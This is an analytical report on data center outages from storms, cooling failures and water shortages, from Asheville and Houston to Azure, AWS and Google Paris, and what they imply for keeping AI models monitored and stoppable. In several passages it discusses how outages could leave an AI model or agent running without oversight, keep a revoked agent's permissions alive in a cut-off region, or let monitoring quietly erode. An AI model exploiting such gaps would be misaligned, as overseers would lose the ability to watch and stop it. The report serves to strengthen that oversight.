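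Hurricane Helene came ashore in Florida on 26 September 2024 and brought record floods to Asheville, hundreds of miles inland. A data center there relied on city water to cool its servers, and the flood had knocked out the city's water system. The center had power but no running water, according to illuminem's summary of an Axios report. Its internet provider was also barely working. More generators or diesel would not have solved either problem.

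NOAA (2024) and NCEI (2024) posted updates during the recovery. Together with WFAE's report, they give this sequence:

| Date in 2024 | State of the center |
|---|---|
| 26 September | Helene comes ashore in Florida |
| 2 October | NOAA has no date for full restoration |
| 11 October | Servers are still offline, and full restoration of the city's water is weeks away. Staff are arranging other ways to cool the servers |
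| 17 October | The internet connection works again. Most incoming data streams have resumed with help from sites in Colorado, Mississippi and Maryland |
| 29 October | Systems are back online and all data streams work. NCEI has recovered more than 80% of the data from the outage |

The archive of more than 65 petabytes survived, including the paper and film records, but for a time nobody could access the data. WFAE reported on 11 October that the center had taken in no new data since 26 September, but NOAA described the intake as limited.

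Most of the new data survived too, because the instruments that collect it kept working and NCEI asked its partners to store their measurements until it could receive them. NOAA says the center normally archives about 229 terabytes a month from more than 130 observing platforms. At that rate, about 250 terabytes would have arrived in the 33 days after landfall, so at most about 50 terabytes were still missing on 29 October. NOAA expected to lose very little data in the end.

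This is a weather-related case in which climate monitoring stopped while the climate itself carried on. The work of keeping and analyzing the record stopped, and the reports on September's climate, due on 8 and 10 October, came late. NOAA's weather forecasts were unaffected, so the public still got warnings.

An AI company could similarly have the servers that run a model store its activity logs locally until the monitoring site came back online. Investigators would then have a complete record, but if the outage lasted as long as NCEI's, a model could misbehave for a month before anyone read the logs. To prevent this, the company could limit how long logs may go unread, perhaps to an hour for an AI agent with wide access, and have the servers stop the model if that limit is reached.

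All the Asheville staff were safe, but NOAA said the flood personally affected every member of the team that prepares the climate reports. NCEI's 300 employees in other places helped with the recovery. Even so, restoring most of the data streams took up to three weeks. An AI incident team can't wait that long, so its backup staff would need working logins and practice with the systems before the storm.

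### Operators that stayed up

Most data centers get through dangerous weather. TechTarget's *Data center providers design for severe weather surge* (2024) cites Uptime Institute figures showing that nearly half of operators had experienced extreme weather that threatened their operations, but just under 10% had suffered an outage or significant disruption from it.

Equinix built its main Miami data center on high ground, with the critical equipment 32 feet above sea level, well above a flood like the one in New York's basements. The building has seven-inch walls and enough fuel for several days. Equinix expected no interruptions from Helene or from Hurricane Milton, which struck Florida two weeks later. But Milton came ashore on the opposite coast, so it did little to test the Miami site. Flexential, another data center company, had two sites in Tampa, much closer to Milton's path. Both stayed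 fully operational, although TechTarget does not report whether they lost grid power.

Before Helene, Flexential also brought in a "go team" of employees from outside the threatened area so that local staff could stay home with their families. It arranged fuel from outside the region to avoid competing with hospitals and other essential services. IT Brew's *How one data center company weathered Hurricane Helene* reports that the storm did not directly hit the company's Florida sites. Some members of the team had come from North Carolina, where Helene caused some of its worst flooding. Their homes may have been far from the damage, but a company choosing backup staff should look at the storm's whole forecast track, including the part inland.

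After Hurricane Ida in 2021, a data center in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, ran on generators for more than 48 hours with a fuel supplier on site, according to Data Center Frontier's *Louisiana Data Centers Rely on Generators in Wake of Hurricane Ida*. Its general manager said outages there rarely last more than 24 hours.

### Houston after Beryl

Hurricane Beryl struck Texas on 8 July 2024 as a Category 1 storm, the weakest kind of hurricane. Even so, it cut power to 2.26 million of the 2.6 million customers of Houston's main utility, and almost a million people and businesses in East Texas were still without it on 12 July, according to S&P Global (2024).

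Lumen, an internet provider, ran its Houston data center on generators but could maintain only what it called "partial service". Insurance Journal's *Houston Struggles With Beryl's Blackouts and Searing Heat* (2024) does not report which services stopped or why. A partial outage like this could stop an AI model's monitoring while the model keeps running.

Three months later Lumen reported that its Florida facilities were running after Milton. Before the storm, it had placed generators and fuel tankers at several locations and stationed technicians outside the predicted impact area. The technicians had satellite phones and phones on FirstNet, a network for emergency services. These preparations may explain the better result, but the storms and the buildings also differed.

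TRG Datacenters, whose site is in Spring, north of Houston, reported no downtime. Its *100% Uptime During Hurricane Beryl* describes a team that slept at the site, five days of fuel, and its own well, so the site didn't depend on city water. The generators are inside the building, so staff could check them every 30 minutes during the storm. The account is also an advertisement, and TRG itself says the site barely lost grid power. It ran on generators for 14 hours as a precaution.

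TRG reports that as many as six carriers, the companies that provide the links into the building, had intermittent trouble across the city, with three or four down at once. Many had failed a day earlier without telling their customers. TRG Datacenters' *Why did the internet and cell phones go out in Houston* explains that many carriers keep equipment in ordinary buildings with 8 to 12 hours of battery power and no generator. A link can therefore survive the wind and fail half a day later, when a team might think the worst is over.

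TRG had 13 carriers in its building. If four were down at once, a customer with one carrier chosen at random had a 31% chance (4 in 13) of being cut off. With two carriers, the chance that both were down was about 8% (4/13 × 3/12), and with three it was about 1.4%. An AI company could make its monitoring much more reliable by paying for a second and third link, provided they don't all run along the same poles.

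Mobile phones were no substitute because many of AT&T's towers, though they withstood the wind, had no power. The company brought in more than 200 portable generators. Its crews had to get around blocked streets and dead traffic lights, and one driver told reporters of visiting 12 gas stations before finding fuel. An engineer at home in Houston could easily have been without power or a phone signal and unable to drive to the data center.

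### The storms of 2025 and 2026

Several recent storms did similar damage to networks. Six days after Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, the operator Digicel had restored only 46% of its mobile sites, according to ETC's *Caribbean Hurricane Melissa Sitrep #02* (2025). Super Typhoon Sinlaku passed north of Guam in April 2026 but still knocked out power across the island and disrupted the water system. Internet traffic fell by as much as 80%, according to Ohlsen's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026).

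In October 2026 Cyclone Arnab struck the coast of Andhra Pradesh in India, where Google and two Indian companies, Adani and Airtel, plan a $15 billion data center. Fortune's *Cyclone Arnab hits India's data-center coast* (2026) reports that data centers along the coast are in the early stages of construction, so their owners can still decide how high to put the pumps. Meteorologists said unusually warm seas had helped fuel the storm.

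The best documented data center loss of these two years happened in Adelaide, Australia, after a storm on the weekend of 16 and 17 May 2026. Flooding cut off power to a data center that housed part of Nectar, a cloud service for Australian researchers. Intersect's *Adelaide Data Centre power outage* (2026) reported on 18 May that the servers were undamaged. The first estimate for repairs was one week, but assessors then found that the damage extended to the public grid, where full repairs would take much longer. The grid company found substitute equipment and restored power by 25 May, but network faults delayed the restart by two more days.

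A 2018 flood in Hobart inundated a data center at the University of Tasmania and destroyed an A$5 million computing cluster that had been running for only about a year, according to iTnews' *University of Tasmania loses $5m HPC cluster to floods*. In Adelaide, the servers stayed dry, but researchers could not use them for about ten days.

The same storm left some staff at Adelaide University unable to connect to the university's network. The university had restored full access by the afternoon of 19 May, so staff could work together again more than a week before Nectar's servers were back.

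When the Adelaide servers came back, Nectar told users that all their virtual machines were switched off and that they would have to restart them by hand. For an AI company, restarting by hand is safe only if staff restart the machines in the right order. With customers waiting, they might start the model first and leave its monitoring for later, so the model would run without oversight after the flood was over. The company could prevent this by configuring the model not to start until its monitoring is running.

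## Cooling failures that disabled management and security services: Azure in 2018 and AWS in 2026

On 4 September 2018 a storm in Texas shut down a Microsoft data center, and customers far from Texas had trouble logging in to, controlling and monitoring their systems. The floods in New York and Adelaide had mostly affected people whose own servers were in the damaged buildings. But cloud companies also use particular buildings to run management services that customers in other regions depend on, so losing one site could leave operators elsewhere unable to see or stop systems that are still running.

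### A thunderstorm in Texas

*Azure Postmortem* (Mikulasik, 2018), a mailing-list post, contains Microsoft's preliminary analysis of a cooling failure in the South Central US region of its Azure cloud, in San Antonio. At 3:42 a.m. local time, lightning caused surges in the region's electricity supply. Part of one data center switched to generators, but the surges also shut off the cooling despite the site's surge suppressors. A thermal buffer, a reserve built into the cooling system, kept temperatures down for a while. When it ran out, equipment began shutting itself down, but parts of the building warmed so quickly that the heat damaged many storage servers before they could turn off.

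Microsoft gave more detail in a conference talk later that year, and SIOS's *Concluding The Azure Outage Post-Mortem Part 3* (2018) reproduces an attendee's notes. The storm had already stopped the chillers at another data center, where staff quickly restarted them. The second data center had spare chillers too, but staff had set the system to manual until they finished testing new equipment, so the spares did not start automatically. Engineers were receiving many alerts at once and did not prioritize the one about the chillers. After 45 minutes the remaining cooling failed. A false fire alarm then forced the staff to evacuate and shut down the fans that moved air through the building. Engineers needed about three and a half hours to get a complete picture of the site. An evacuation like this would also remove the people on site who could, as a last resort, stop an AI model by cutting the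 power.

Repairs were slow because Microsoft had to move customers' data off the damaged servers and check it for errors. Visual Studio Team Services (VSTS), which software teams use to store and release their code, took more than 21 hours to recover in the region. According to Microsoft's *Postmortem* (2018), further faults followed, and the incident ended more than 38 hours after VSTS went down.

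### How the failure reached other regions

The Register (2018) reported on the day of the outage that Azure's other regions seemed to be running. It also reported that trouble with a central management system, which it identified as Azure Resource Manager, would cause problems for administrators worldwide. In a later analysis, Microsoft attributed the trouble to an older system, Azure Service Manager, which some customers still used to control their machines.

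Microsoft listed six services that had trouble outside the region, according to Data Center Dynamics (2018). The table shows four of them and the separate status page for VSTS. The reasons are Microsoft's, taken from its own postmortem and from reports by Data Center Dynamics, TechTarget (*Learn from these Microsoft's Azure outage postmortem takeaways*) and Mackie (2018, *Microsoft's Cloud Outage Postmortem*).

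| Service | Trouble outside Texas | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Service Manager | Requests everywhere were slow or failed | Its main site was in the region, and it had no automatic failover |
| Azure Active Directory, the login service | Slow logins and timeouts | Other sites could not handle the extra traffic |
| Application Insights, which monitors customers' programs | Problems in several regions | It depended on the login service and on systems that route data |
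| Azure status page | Unavailable for most of the outage | Heavy traffic and a wrong setting for adding servers |
| VSTS status page | Out of date for the first few hours | Its data and the tools for updating it were in the region |

The login service was designed to survive the loss of a site by running in many places. When the Texas site began to shut down, the service sent login requests to the others. But requests rose sharply as people on the US East Coast started work. According to SIOS, the service normally added servers when traffic grew, but it needed Azure Service Manager to do so, and that was down. A bug also made Microsoft's Office programs retry failed logins aggressively, which added traffic.

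Spare sites may not be enough. Suppose, for example, that three login sites each run at 70% of capacity. If one fails, each of the others takes on half of its work and has to run at 105%. If they can't add servers, they have to turn some users away, and if those users keep retrying, the load grows further.

In Texas, the loss of one site therefore affected control of customers' machines, then logins, and then monitoring. An AI company needs much the same functions for shutdown, incident response and monitoring. Some monitoring also came back late. Microsoft's *Known Issue* (2018) describes a business product whose page for monitoring customers' systems was the last known part still failing.

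People could also mistake the outage's symptoms for an attack. In *Azure outage in their South Central region*, posted to another mailing list, Bryant (2018) reported that one Office 365 customer got a login error indicating that an account didn't exist. Another customer's password failed, then worked a few minutes later. The Office 365 status page showed no issues. An AI incident team that saw such errors might conclude that an intruder, or the model itself, had deleted its accounts, and spend the first hour investigating an attack that had not happened.

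An automatic safeguard in VSTS failed because it counted requests to all regions together. VSTS had software "circuit breakers" that stopped requests to a service once too many failed, so that users quickly got a reduced page instead of waiting. Only requests to Texas were failing, so the overall failure rate stayed too low to trigger the breaker for user profiles, and engineers had to trigger it by hand. An AI company's alarms could have the same flaw. If the company monitors its model in ten equally busy regions and raises an alarm when 20% of all checks fail, it could lose all monitoring in one region without an alarm, because only 10% of its checks would be failing.

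### Why engineers waited

Microsoft had copies of the VSTS data in a second region but did not switch to them. The copying was asynchronous, meaning the system saved each change in Texas first and sent it to the other region later. Switching would have lost any changes that had not arrived yet.

Synchronous copying avoids this loss because the system does not accept a change until both regions have saved it. But each round trip between Texas and the paired region took about 70 milliseconds, so a job that made 100 changes one after another would have taken seven seconds longer. A slowdown in either region would also have slowed the other.

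Buck Hodges, who directed engineering for the product, wrote in Microsoft's postmortem that some customers would have accepted losing data to get back to work sooner, while others would have waited as long as necessary. Hodges did not want to make that choice for them. The length of the wait was also hard to predict, since repair estimates are "almost always too optimistic". Only Azure's storage team could have switched the stored data to the other region.

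The choice is easier for AI monitoring, because investigators may miss something important if a company loses the last minute of a model's logs, but 21 hours without monitoring would be much worse. The missing minute may also still be on the disks at the failed site. Microsoft ultimately lost no customer data, according to the notes that SIOS published. An AI company could therefore plan to switch its monitoring to another region as soon as a site fails, even if it prefers to wait before moving customers' data.

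### Overheating in Northern Virginia

In May 2026 a data center overheated in AWS's us-east-1 region in Northern Virginia. The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* calls this the company's oldest and busiest region. The site was in one of the region's availability zones. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces AWS's status updates, which give this timeline:

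| Time in Virginia | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May, 7:20 p.m. | Servers begin to fail as the data center overheats |
| 7 May, 8:06 p.m. | AWS shifts traffic for most services away from the zone |
| 8 May, 12:12 a.m. | Part of the equipment has power again |
| 8 May, 4:50 p.m. | Cooling is back to its earlier capacity |
| 8 May, 11:04 p.m. | AWS closes the incident, with a small number of machines and disks still impaired |

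AWS attributed the failures to a loss of power during a "thermal event". It said servers shut down automatically when they overheated, to protect the hardware. Restoring the cooling took 21 and a half hours, and AWS brought the racks back in phases as capacity returned.

When The Next Web published its report, AWS had not said whether faulty equipment, the weather or both caused the cooling shortfall. Whatever the cause, the event shows what depends on a single site.

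The best documented case is the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, where nearly all trading stopped at 7:48 p.m. Coinbase's *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026) reports that several chillers had failed at once in a single hall. Coinbase matched buyers with sellers on a group of five servers in one building, which needed a quorum of three to work. This rule prevents servers that have lost contact with each other from recording conflicting trades. Three servers went down, leaving the group without a quorum. Coinbase had no automatic way to move the group to another zone, and engineers had to change the software during the outage because it was written on the assumption that it would find all five servers at startup.

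Coinbase restored its quorum at 12:06 a.m. but did not fully reopen its markets until 3:49 a.m., largely because of a second failure. Coinbase used AWS's Managed Streaming for Apache Kafka to pass messages between its programs. When some of the service's servers fail, the others should take over their work. Coinbase says a defect in the AWS management service prevented this, even for systems spread over three zones. In its updates, AWS confirmed that the messaging service had timeouts but did not mention a defect. Coinbase's engineers, working with AWS, had to reassign the work by hand.

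Coinbase at first said that failures affected several AWS zones, according to CX Today's *Coinbase Customers Left Hot Under the Collar*, but AWS reported a problem in only one. The defect might explain the difference, because a company whose three-zone system has stopped could easily conclude that more than one zone has failed.

AWS also reported that customers across the region had errors with Redshift, its service for analyzing large amounts of data. The errors affected queries, restarts and failover, and AWS traced them to another service that Redshift depended on. An AI company that used Redshift to analyze its model's logs could have lost the ability to do so while the model kept running in a healthy zone.

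A security tool can also fail together with the site that hosts it. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS us-east-1 outage impacting Cloud NGFW Services* (2026) reported problems with a cloud firewall, which inspects network traffic and blocks what a customer's rules forbid. The company marked the incident resolved 22.5 hours after its first notice. The notices do not include the number of customers affected or whether the firewall failed open (letting traffic through) or closed (blocking it). If it failed open, a customer's servers in a healthy zone might have kept running without their usual protection.

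Many other customers probably noticed little. AWS said existing machines in the other zones were unaffected. MongoDB's *AWS Availability Zone use1-az4 in US-EAST-1 Region is Impaired* (2026) describes how the company's database service repaired affected servers and created new ones in healthy zones. Another database company, ScyllaDB (2026), reported early in the outage that it had seen no data loss or effect on customers. The derivatives exchange CME had trouble with a trading platform at the same time but did not say whether AWS was the cause.

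When Coinbase reopened, it let customers cancel old orders at 2:25 a.m. and allowed new trades only later. An AI company could also use this approach after an outage, with staff cancelling its AI agents' leftover jobs before letting the agents start new ones.

### A water leak in Paris

In April 2023, a cooling pipe leak in Google's Paris region disrupted management services as far away as the United States and Asia. The leak, which was unrelated to weather, began at 1:46 a.m. Paris time on 26 April in a part of the building that Google did not run. Water entered a battery room, and a fire started there. The fire brigade ordered Google to cut power to the whole building, and the shutdown began at 8:04 a.m., according to Google Cloud (2023).

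The region had three buildings with separate power and cooling, so it should have survived the loss of one. Google kept the region's management records in a Spanner database, which had three copies and needed at least two of them to be available. Each building should have had one copy, but by mistake two were in the building that lost power, so the database stopped. The login service and most other management services in the region depended on it.

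This also stopped work in the two healthy buildings. Some customers had paid for disks with copies in two zones, and 79% of those disks had one copy in the failed building. The disks could have kept running on the other copy, but they needed Spanner to coordinate the two. Without it, they switched to a read-only safe mode. The list of affected services also included the region's logging service and a Google product that runs AI models on large batches of data.

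Customers in other regions lost part of the Cloud Console, the website they use to manage their systems. Some of its pages requested data from every region and failed when Paris did not respond, instead of showing the results from the other regions. The Stack's *Fire, water, hit Google Cloud in Paris* (2023) describes a complete worldwide outage of the console lasting nearly four and a half hours. Google's later report describes a narrower failure, in which some pages and management operations were unavailable. Engineers fixed the problem by removing Paris from the list of regions.

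When the database came back, Google kept the region's login service offline for almost two more hours because the access rules in Paris had received no updates for 13 hours. If a customer had withdrawn someone's access during that time, the Paris servers would still have let that person in. Google chose to have the service fail closed until the rules were up to date.

An AI company would face the same problem if it withdrew a misbehaving agent's access. A region that was cut off at the time would not receive the change, so the agent could still use its old permissions there. The company could make those permissions expire after a few minutes unless the region renewed them, but a longer break in the connection would then also stop agents that were behaving well.

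### Can systems run unmanaged?

These cases support a simple argument:

1. Management services run in particular buildings.
2. Those buildings can fail.
3. When they do, systems elsewhere that depend on the services keep running.
4. Systems can therefore run while nobody is able to manage them.

The first premise is true of every cloud company, although some services run in many more places than others. AWS's *Appendix A*, part of its advice on designing for failures, says that the service for managing customers' accounts is in us-east-1 and a service for managing large networks is in us-west-2, in Oregon. In 2018, Azure Service Manager's main site was in Texas.

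Site failures in Texas, Virginia and Paris already support the second premise well. Weather caused only the Texas failure, and chillers in manual mode and a misjudged alert also contributed to it.

The evidence for the third premise is mixed. In Paris, disks stopped accepting changes when the management database failed, so many systems in the region could not keep working. Systems in other regions have kept working, most clearly during the software failure at AWS in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that virtual machines already running in us-east-1 stayed healthy throughout, although customers could not start new ones for hours.

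The conclusion is too strong if "unmanaged" means that no command gets through. In 2018, requests to Azure Service Manager were slow and some failed, but others must have succeeded. The Paris failure disabled operations that needed responses from every region, and Google did not report that customers elsewhere had lost every way to stop a machine. Partial failures would still be dangerous if the command that failed was the one that would have stopped a harmful AI agent.

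The 2025 failure came closest to a loss of control. AWS's management system holds a "lease" on each physical server, which it must renew every few minutes. When renewals failed, the leases began to expire. Virtual machines on a server without a lease kept running, but their state couldn't change until the server had a new one. Stopping a machine is a change of state, so a stop command sent in the usual way might have had to wait. AWS had leases on all its servers again about five hours and 40 minutes after the failure began. AWS does not mention any customer who tried to stop a machine and couldn't, so the possible delay is an inference from how the system works.

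A cloud company can also cut the power when its software does not respond. In Paris, Google's engineers learned of the fire brigade's order at 7:51 a.m. and had the building completely off 38 minutes later. That stopped everything inside, but an AI model with copies in ten buildings would have kept running in the other nine. A customer would also have to persuade the cloud company to switch off a building that other customers were using.

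None of these incidents is known to have left an advanced AI model running without oversight. The outages at AI companies in July and September 2026 tested those companies' safety services more directly.

### Spare regions and emergency logins

Cloud engineers can reasonably reply that a company can run its management services in several regions and keep an emergency login that works when the usual services are down. A single storm would then be very unlikely to disable both.

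Emergency logins are practical on AWS because the servers that check existing logins should keep working when login management fails. During such a failure, customers may be unable to create users, change passwords or add permissions. AWS therefore advises them to create an emergency administrator in advance, with all the permissions it will need, and lock its password and keys in a vault.

Some evidence suggests that spare regions work too. During the 2025 failure, customers who kept copies of their AWS databases in other regions could still use them, although changes passed slowly to and from us-east-1. MongoDB's repairs in 2026 show that moving work between zones can succeed during a real cooling failure.

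But a backup can fail for reasons nobody anticipated. In October 2025, AWS's customer support system moved to another region as planned. A separate system that checked customers' accounts then began to return invalid answers, and the support system blocked legitimate users for almost three hours. AWS had designed the support system to "fail open", letting users through, if the check didn't respond, but not if it returned wrong answers. If an AI monitor lost its data and kept reporting "no problem", the failure would be even harder to notice, because nobody would be locked out.

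An emergency login can also depend on the region that failed. For up to an hour and a half in 2025, customers using their root credential, the master login for an account, got errors when signing in to the AWS management website in other regions. Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* warns that a company leaving us-east-1 may be unable to redirect its traffic by changing its internet address records, because the service that accepts those changes depends on us-east-1. Health checks prepared in advance can avoid this problem because they run on servers around the world.

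Running management services in many regions does not protect against a fault that spreads to all of them. *Deep Dive* (Burns and Pannell, 2022) describes a failure of Azure Resource Manager, the single global entry point through which customers manage Azure. For 35 hours, 3% of management requests worldwide had problems, mainly in regions in the United States, Europe and Asia. A storm could not have caused this directly. The failure gives an AI company a reason to have at least one way of stopping the model that does not use the same software as the others.

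Practice is the only way to find out whether these preparations work. After the 2018 outage, Microsoft promised to rehearse moving VSTS between regions and to put its internal tools in more than one of them. Coinbase made a similar promise about rehearsals in 2026. An AI company could deliberately cut off one region while a harmless test model runs in another, then ask the night shift to stop the model using only the emergency login. The company should also test the vault. In 2022, Google customers who had stored their passwords and keys only in the London region could not get them for over an hour, so at least one copy of the emergency login should be on paper, in a safe that someone can reach on foot.

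## Water shortage and the cooling of servers

The data centers in Texas and Virginia overheated because their cooling equipment stopped. Cooling can also fail when the equipment works but the water runs out, as in Asheville in 2024. Municipal systems supply 97% of the water that US data centers use, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), so most sites depend on the same pipes as nearby homes.

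### How evaporation removes heat

In a cooling tower, warm water from the building falls through a stream of outside air. Part of it evaporates, and the rest cools down and goes back inside. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules of heat. A site that has to get rid of 100 megawatts, or 100 megajoules per second, therefore has to evaporate

100 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 41.7 kilograms per second

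That comes to about 3,600 cubic meters (950,000 gallons) a day. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators have to drain some of the remaining water before it gets too concentrated. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about three quarters of the water US data centers take in evaporates. At that ratio, the site needs 4,800 cubic meters (nearly 1.3 million gallons) a day.

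The alternative to a cooling tower is a dry cooler, a radiator with fans, which cannot cool a liquid below the temperature of the outside air. A cooling tower can get close to the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that air can reach when water evaporates into it. On a 38°C day with 25% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 23°C, so the tower works roughly as well as a dry cooler would on a mild day.

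### The hottest day

Over a year, data centers use a small share of the public water supply. Han and colleagues project that this share will be 0.6% to 1.1% of US public water withdrawals in 2030. But a town has to build its pipes, pumps and treatment plants for the day of highest demand, and data centers need most of their water in hot weather.

Some cooling designs reduce annual water use much more than peak daily use. Many newer sites use dry coolers and spray water into the incoming air only when it is hot. In the study's planning figures, this uses about seven eighths less water over the year than cooling towers, but the peak for 100 megawatts of computing falls only from 2.5 million to about 1 million gallons a day. The developer of one planned AI data center in Wisconsin expects it to need cooling water for at most 480 hours a year. The site would use an average of 23,000 gallons a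 day, but the developer has asked for up to 700,000.

Engineers call the ratio of the highest day's use to the average day's use the peaking factor. Han and colleagues collected these values:

| Water user | Peaking factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Typical mix of customers without data centers | 1.5–2.5 | Planning experience |
| Part of The Dalles, Oregon, where a data center with cooling towers uses most of the water | 2.2 | Measured |
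| A data center in Iowa that uses water mainly in summer | At least 6.5 | Estimated from monthly bills |
| Data centers in one Virginia utility's area, 2024 | 10 | Measured |
| The planned site in Wisconsin | About 30 | Developer's request |

Few towns have that much spare capacity. In the US Environmental Protection Agency's latest national survey, from 2006, systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people had an average of 0.84 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity on their busiest day. A single 100-megawatt site could use all of it. Han and colleagues think the situation is similar now or worse.

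Drought can reduce the water supply in the same weeks. During Virginia's statewide drought in June 2026, data centers faced the same restrictions as all other water customers (Heckt, 2026, *Amid statewide drought conditions, data centers face same restrictions*). A shortage can also affect a data center that did little to cause it. Low water in the Colorado River has forced deep water cuts in Arizona, and researchers do not blame data centers for them, according to Tucson Weekly's *'No Extra Water'* (2026).

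### How much new capacity data centers need

Han and colleagues estimated peak water demand for the whole country from the water and energy use that 12 large companies published for 2024. The sample covers about 86% of the computing in technology companies' own very large data centers, but only 22% of the computing in data centers that rent out space. The researchers calculated how much water the companies used per unit of computing energy, applied that rate to projected growth, and multiplied the resulting daily average by a peaking factor of 4.5.

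Researchers found that US data centers will need between 697 million and 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity from 2024 to 2030. New York City uses about 1,000 million gallons a day. If the industry cuts its water use per unit of energy by 10% every year, the range falls to 227–604 million. The result depends heavily on the peaking factor (the ratio of peak-day to average-day water use), which the researchers based mainly on data from northern Virginia. If the true average peaking factor were 9, the country would need twice as much new capacity.

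The study proposes that companies publish their peak water use for each site, help pay for local water systems, and add as much capacity as they take. It measures the last of these with a score:

(capacity added − capacity allocated to the data center) ÷ capacity the town has available

If a town has 2 million gallons of water a day available and a data center takes 1.2 million without adding any, the score is −0.6. A score below −1 means the town doesn't have enough water. A data center with a good score would help the town grow, but it would still be vulnerable to a broken pipe.

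Han and colleagues also want water and electricity companies to plan together. Data centers would evaporate more water when the grid is short of power, and use more electricity when water is short. This could work well in an ordinary summer, but a heat wave during a drought can strain both supplies at once.

### Which figures to trust

Estimates of the industry's water use vary widely. In *Estimating data center water use*, Masanet (2026) reviewed 31 studies and used the highest and lowest assumptions from those on the United States to calculate totals for 2030. These totals, which include the water used to generate electricity, differed about 24-fold. More than three quarters of the studies used cooling figures that did not clearly match the places, dates or equipment they described.

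Such figures can be checked against the amount of water needed to remove heat by evaporation, which is 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. The highest national estimate in the review is 2.5 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing, in data centers that use a total of 1.75 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers. Removing all of that heat by evaporation would take 2.6 liters, so the estimate assumes that nearly all the heat from US data centers leaves by evaporation, all year round. The companies in Han and colleagues' sample averaged about 0.6 liters.

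Only one of the 31 studies, by Han and colleagues, calculated how much peak capacity data centers need, and it was still under peer review. Its national total is a rough guide. The measured peaks in Oregon and Virginia are more reliable because they come from water utilities, but few such measurements are public. In September 2026 the governor of Texas urged regulators to penalize developers that do not disclose their water use, according to *The Stream, September 15, 2026* (Thorsberg, 2026).

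Laudisio, Cotran and colleagues at S&P Global compared the locations of 9,055 data centers with projections of water stress, the share of the local renewable water supply that people, farms and industry use. They found that 43% of the sites are in areas of high water stress in the 2020s, rising to 45% by the 2050s if emissions stay fairly high, so most of the exposure exists already. But the projections are ten-year averages for whole river basins, and they don't show whether one town's pipes can supply a data center on a hot afternoon.

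The same report gives the example of a 5-megawatt data center using more than a billion gallons of water a year. Removing all the heat from 5 megawatts by evaporation would take about 17 million gallons a year, so the example is too high by a factor of more than 50. The example illustrates water use and does not affect the report's projections of water stress.

### Cooling without water

A company can avoid most of this by using dry coolers, but they use more electricity. According to company disclosures that Han and colleagues cite, evaporative systems use 10% to 35% less electricity than dry ones in peak summer conditions. One reason is that the power a fan needs rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so running the fans 20% faster takes about 73% more power.

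Suppose a site has a 120-megawatt grid connection, which supports 100 megawatts of computing when the site cools with water. If dry cooling adds 15 megawatts of demand for every 100 megawatts of computing, each megawatt of computing draws 1.35 megawatts in total, and the same connection supports only 89 megawatts of computing (120 ÷ 1.35). On a hot day without water, the operator has to switch off 11% of the servers, and these should not include the ones that monitor the AI model.

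Developers have started promoting systems that use much less water in drought-stressed places, according to *AI's Water Strain Includes Surging Demand From Electricity Use* (Woody and Chediak, 2026). Many companies call their systems "closed-loop", which can be misleading because, as Masanet explains, the liquid flowing past the chips may circulate for years while a tower outside evaporates water to cool that liquid. Filling the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt site takes at most about 1,500 cubic meters of water, less than half of what the site would use in one day if it removed all its heat by evaporating water.

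Meta's planned data center in Lebanon, Indiana, has a closed-loop cooling system and will use no water for most of the year, but Meta has secured 8 million gallons a day for the hottest days. Evaporating three quarters of that water would remove nearly two thirds of the heat from a one-gigawatt site.

Newer AI chips may ease the trade-off because they can be cooled with warmer liquid. By Masanet's rule of thumb, a dry cooler can supply the racks with 45°C liquid without a chiller until the outside air reaches about 40°C, a temperature London passed in July 2022. Han and colleagues add that air still cools 20% or more of the load in liquid-cooled AI racks, and this air-cooled share needs lower temperatures.

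### Refused, delayed or switched off

The best documented case of a water utility restricting data centers is in West Des Moines, Iowa. In 2022 the utility said it would consider new data center projects only if they could "significantly reduce peak water usage from the current levels". It wanted to keep enough water for its other customers.

Monthly records from 2022 to 2025 help explain the concern. One large data center used 4.3 times as much water in its highest month as in an average one, a far sharper peak than any other large customer's. It used relatively little in the cooler months, but its summer use was high enough to make it the utility's largest customer for all of 2024 and again in 2025. The restriction applied to future projects, and the existing site kept its water supply.

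The other cases that Han and colleagues and Laudisio and colleagues describe also concern new sites, or measures that a utility only discussed:

| Place | What happened | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Newton County, Georgia | A developer asked for about 6 million gallons a day, more than the existing system could supply | Request the county could not meet |
| Lebanon, Indiana | Meta's full water supply is due in 2031, so the site may not reach full capacity before then | Delay |
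| Santiago, Chile | A court halted construction of a Google data center after local residents sued | Halted construction |
| Southern Nevada | Local rules ban evaporative cooling in new developments | Design rule |
| Thames Water's area, England | The utility discussed restricting data centers' water use in the hottest periods | Option under discussion |

None of these cases involved switching off running servers. Laudisio and colleagues mention a "limited number of cases of business interruption due to restricted water access" but do not name any. Asheville's servers did stop for lack of water, but because of a flood rather than rationing. The evidence that drought can stop a working data center is therefore still weak.

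Utilities may find it easier to refuse a new customer than to cut off an existing one. California Water Association's *What You Need to Know About Data Centers & Water* states that "existing customers come first", and a data center becomes an existing customer once it is connected. That priority might not protect it in a severe drought. Frank (2026) warns in *Heat waves and drought imperil data center operations, report says* that water restrictions could force periodic shutdowns.

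### Months or hours of warning

A drought usually develops over months, which gives an AI company time to move its work. Cruzes ranks batch analysis, which can be delayed and run anywhere, as the easiest AI work to move. Much of the analysis of a model's logs is batch work. The company could therefore set up a second copy of its monitoring in another river basin, check that it works, and only then move the model.

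A slow shortage also makes it easy to weaken monitoring without noticing. A company that has to give up a few servers every week might check only half of its model's conversations, then only a tenth. Each cut would look small and temporary, but together they could leave the model almost unmonitored all summer. The company could prevent this by setting a minimum level of monitoring in advance and reducing the model's traffic whenever it can't meet that level.

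A broken main gives far less time. In Asheville, the storm washed out both main pipes from the reservoir that provides about 80% of the city's water, along with a bypass line buried 25 feet underground (King, 2026, *The era of cheap water is over*). This was a common-cause failure, so a second connection to the same reservoir would not have helped.

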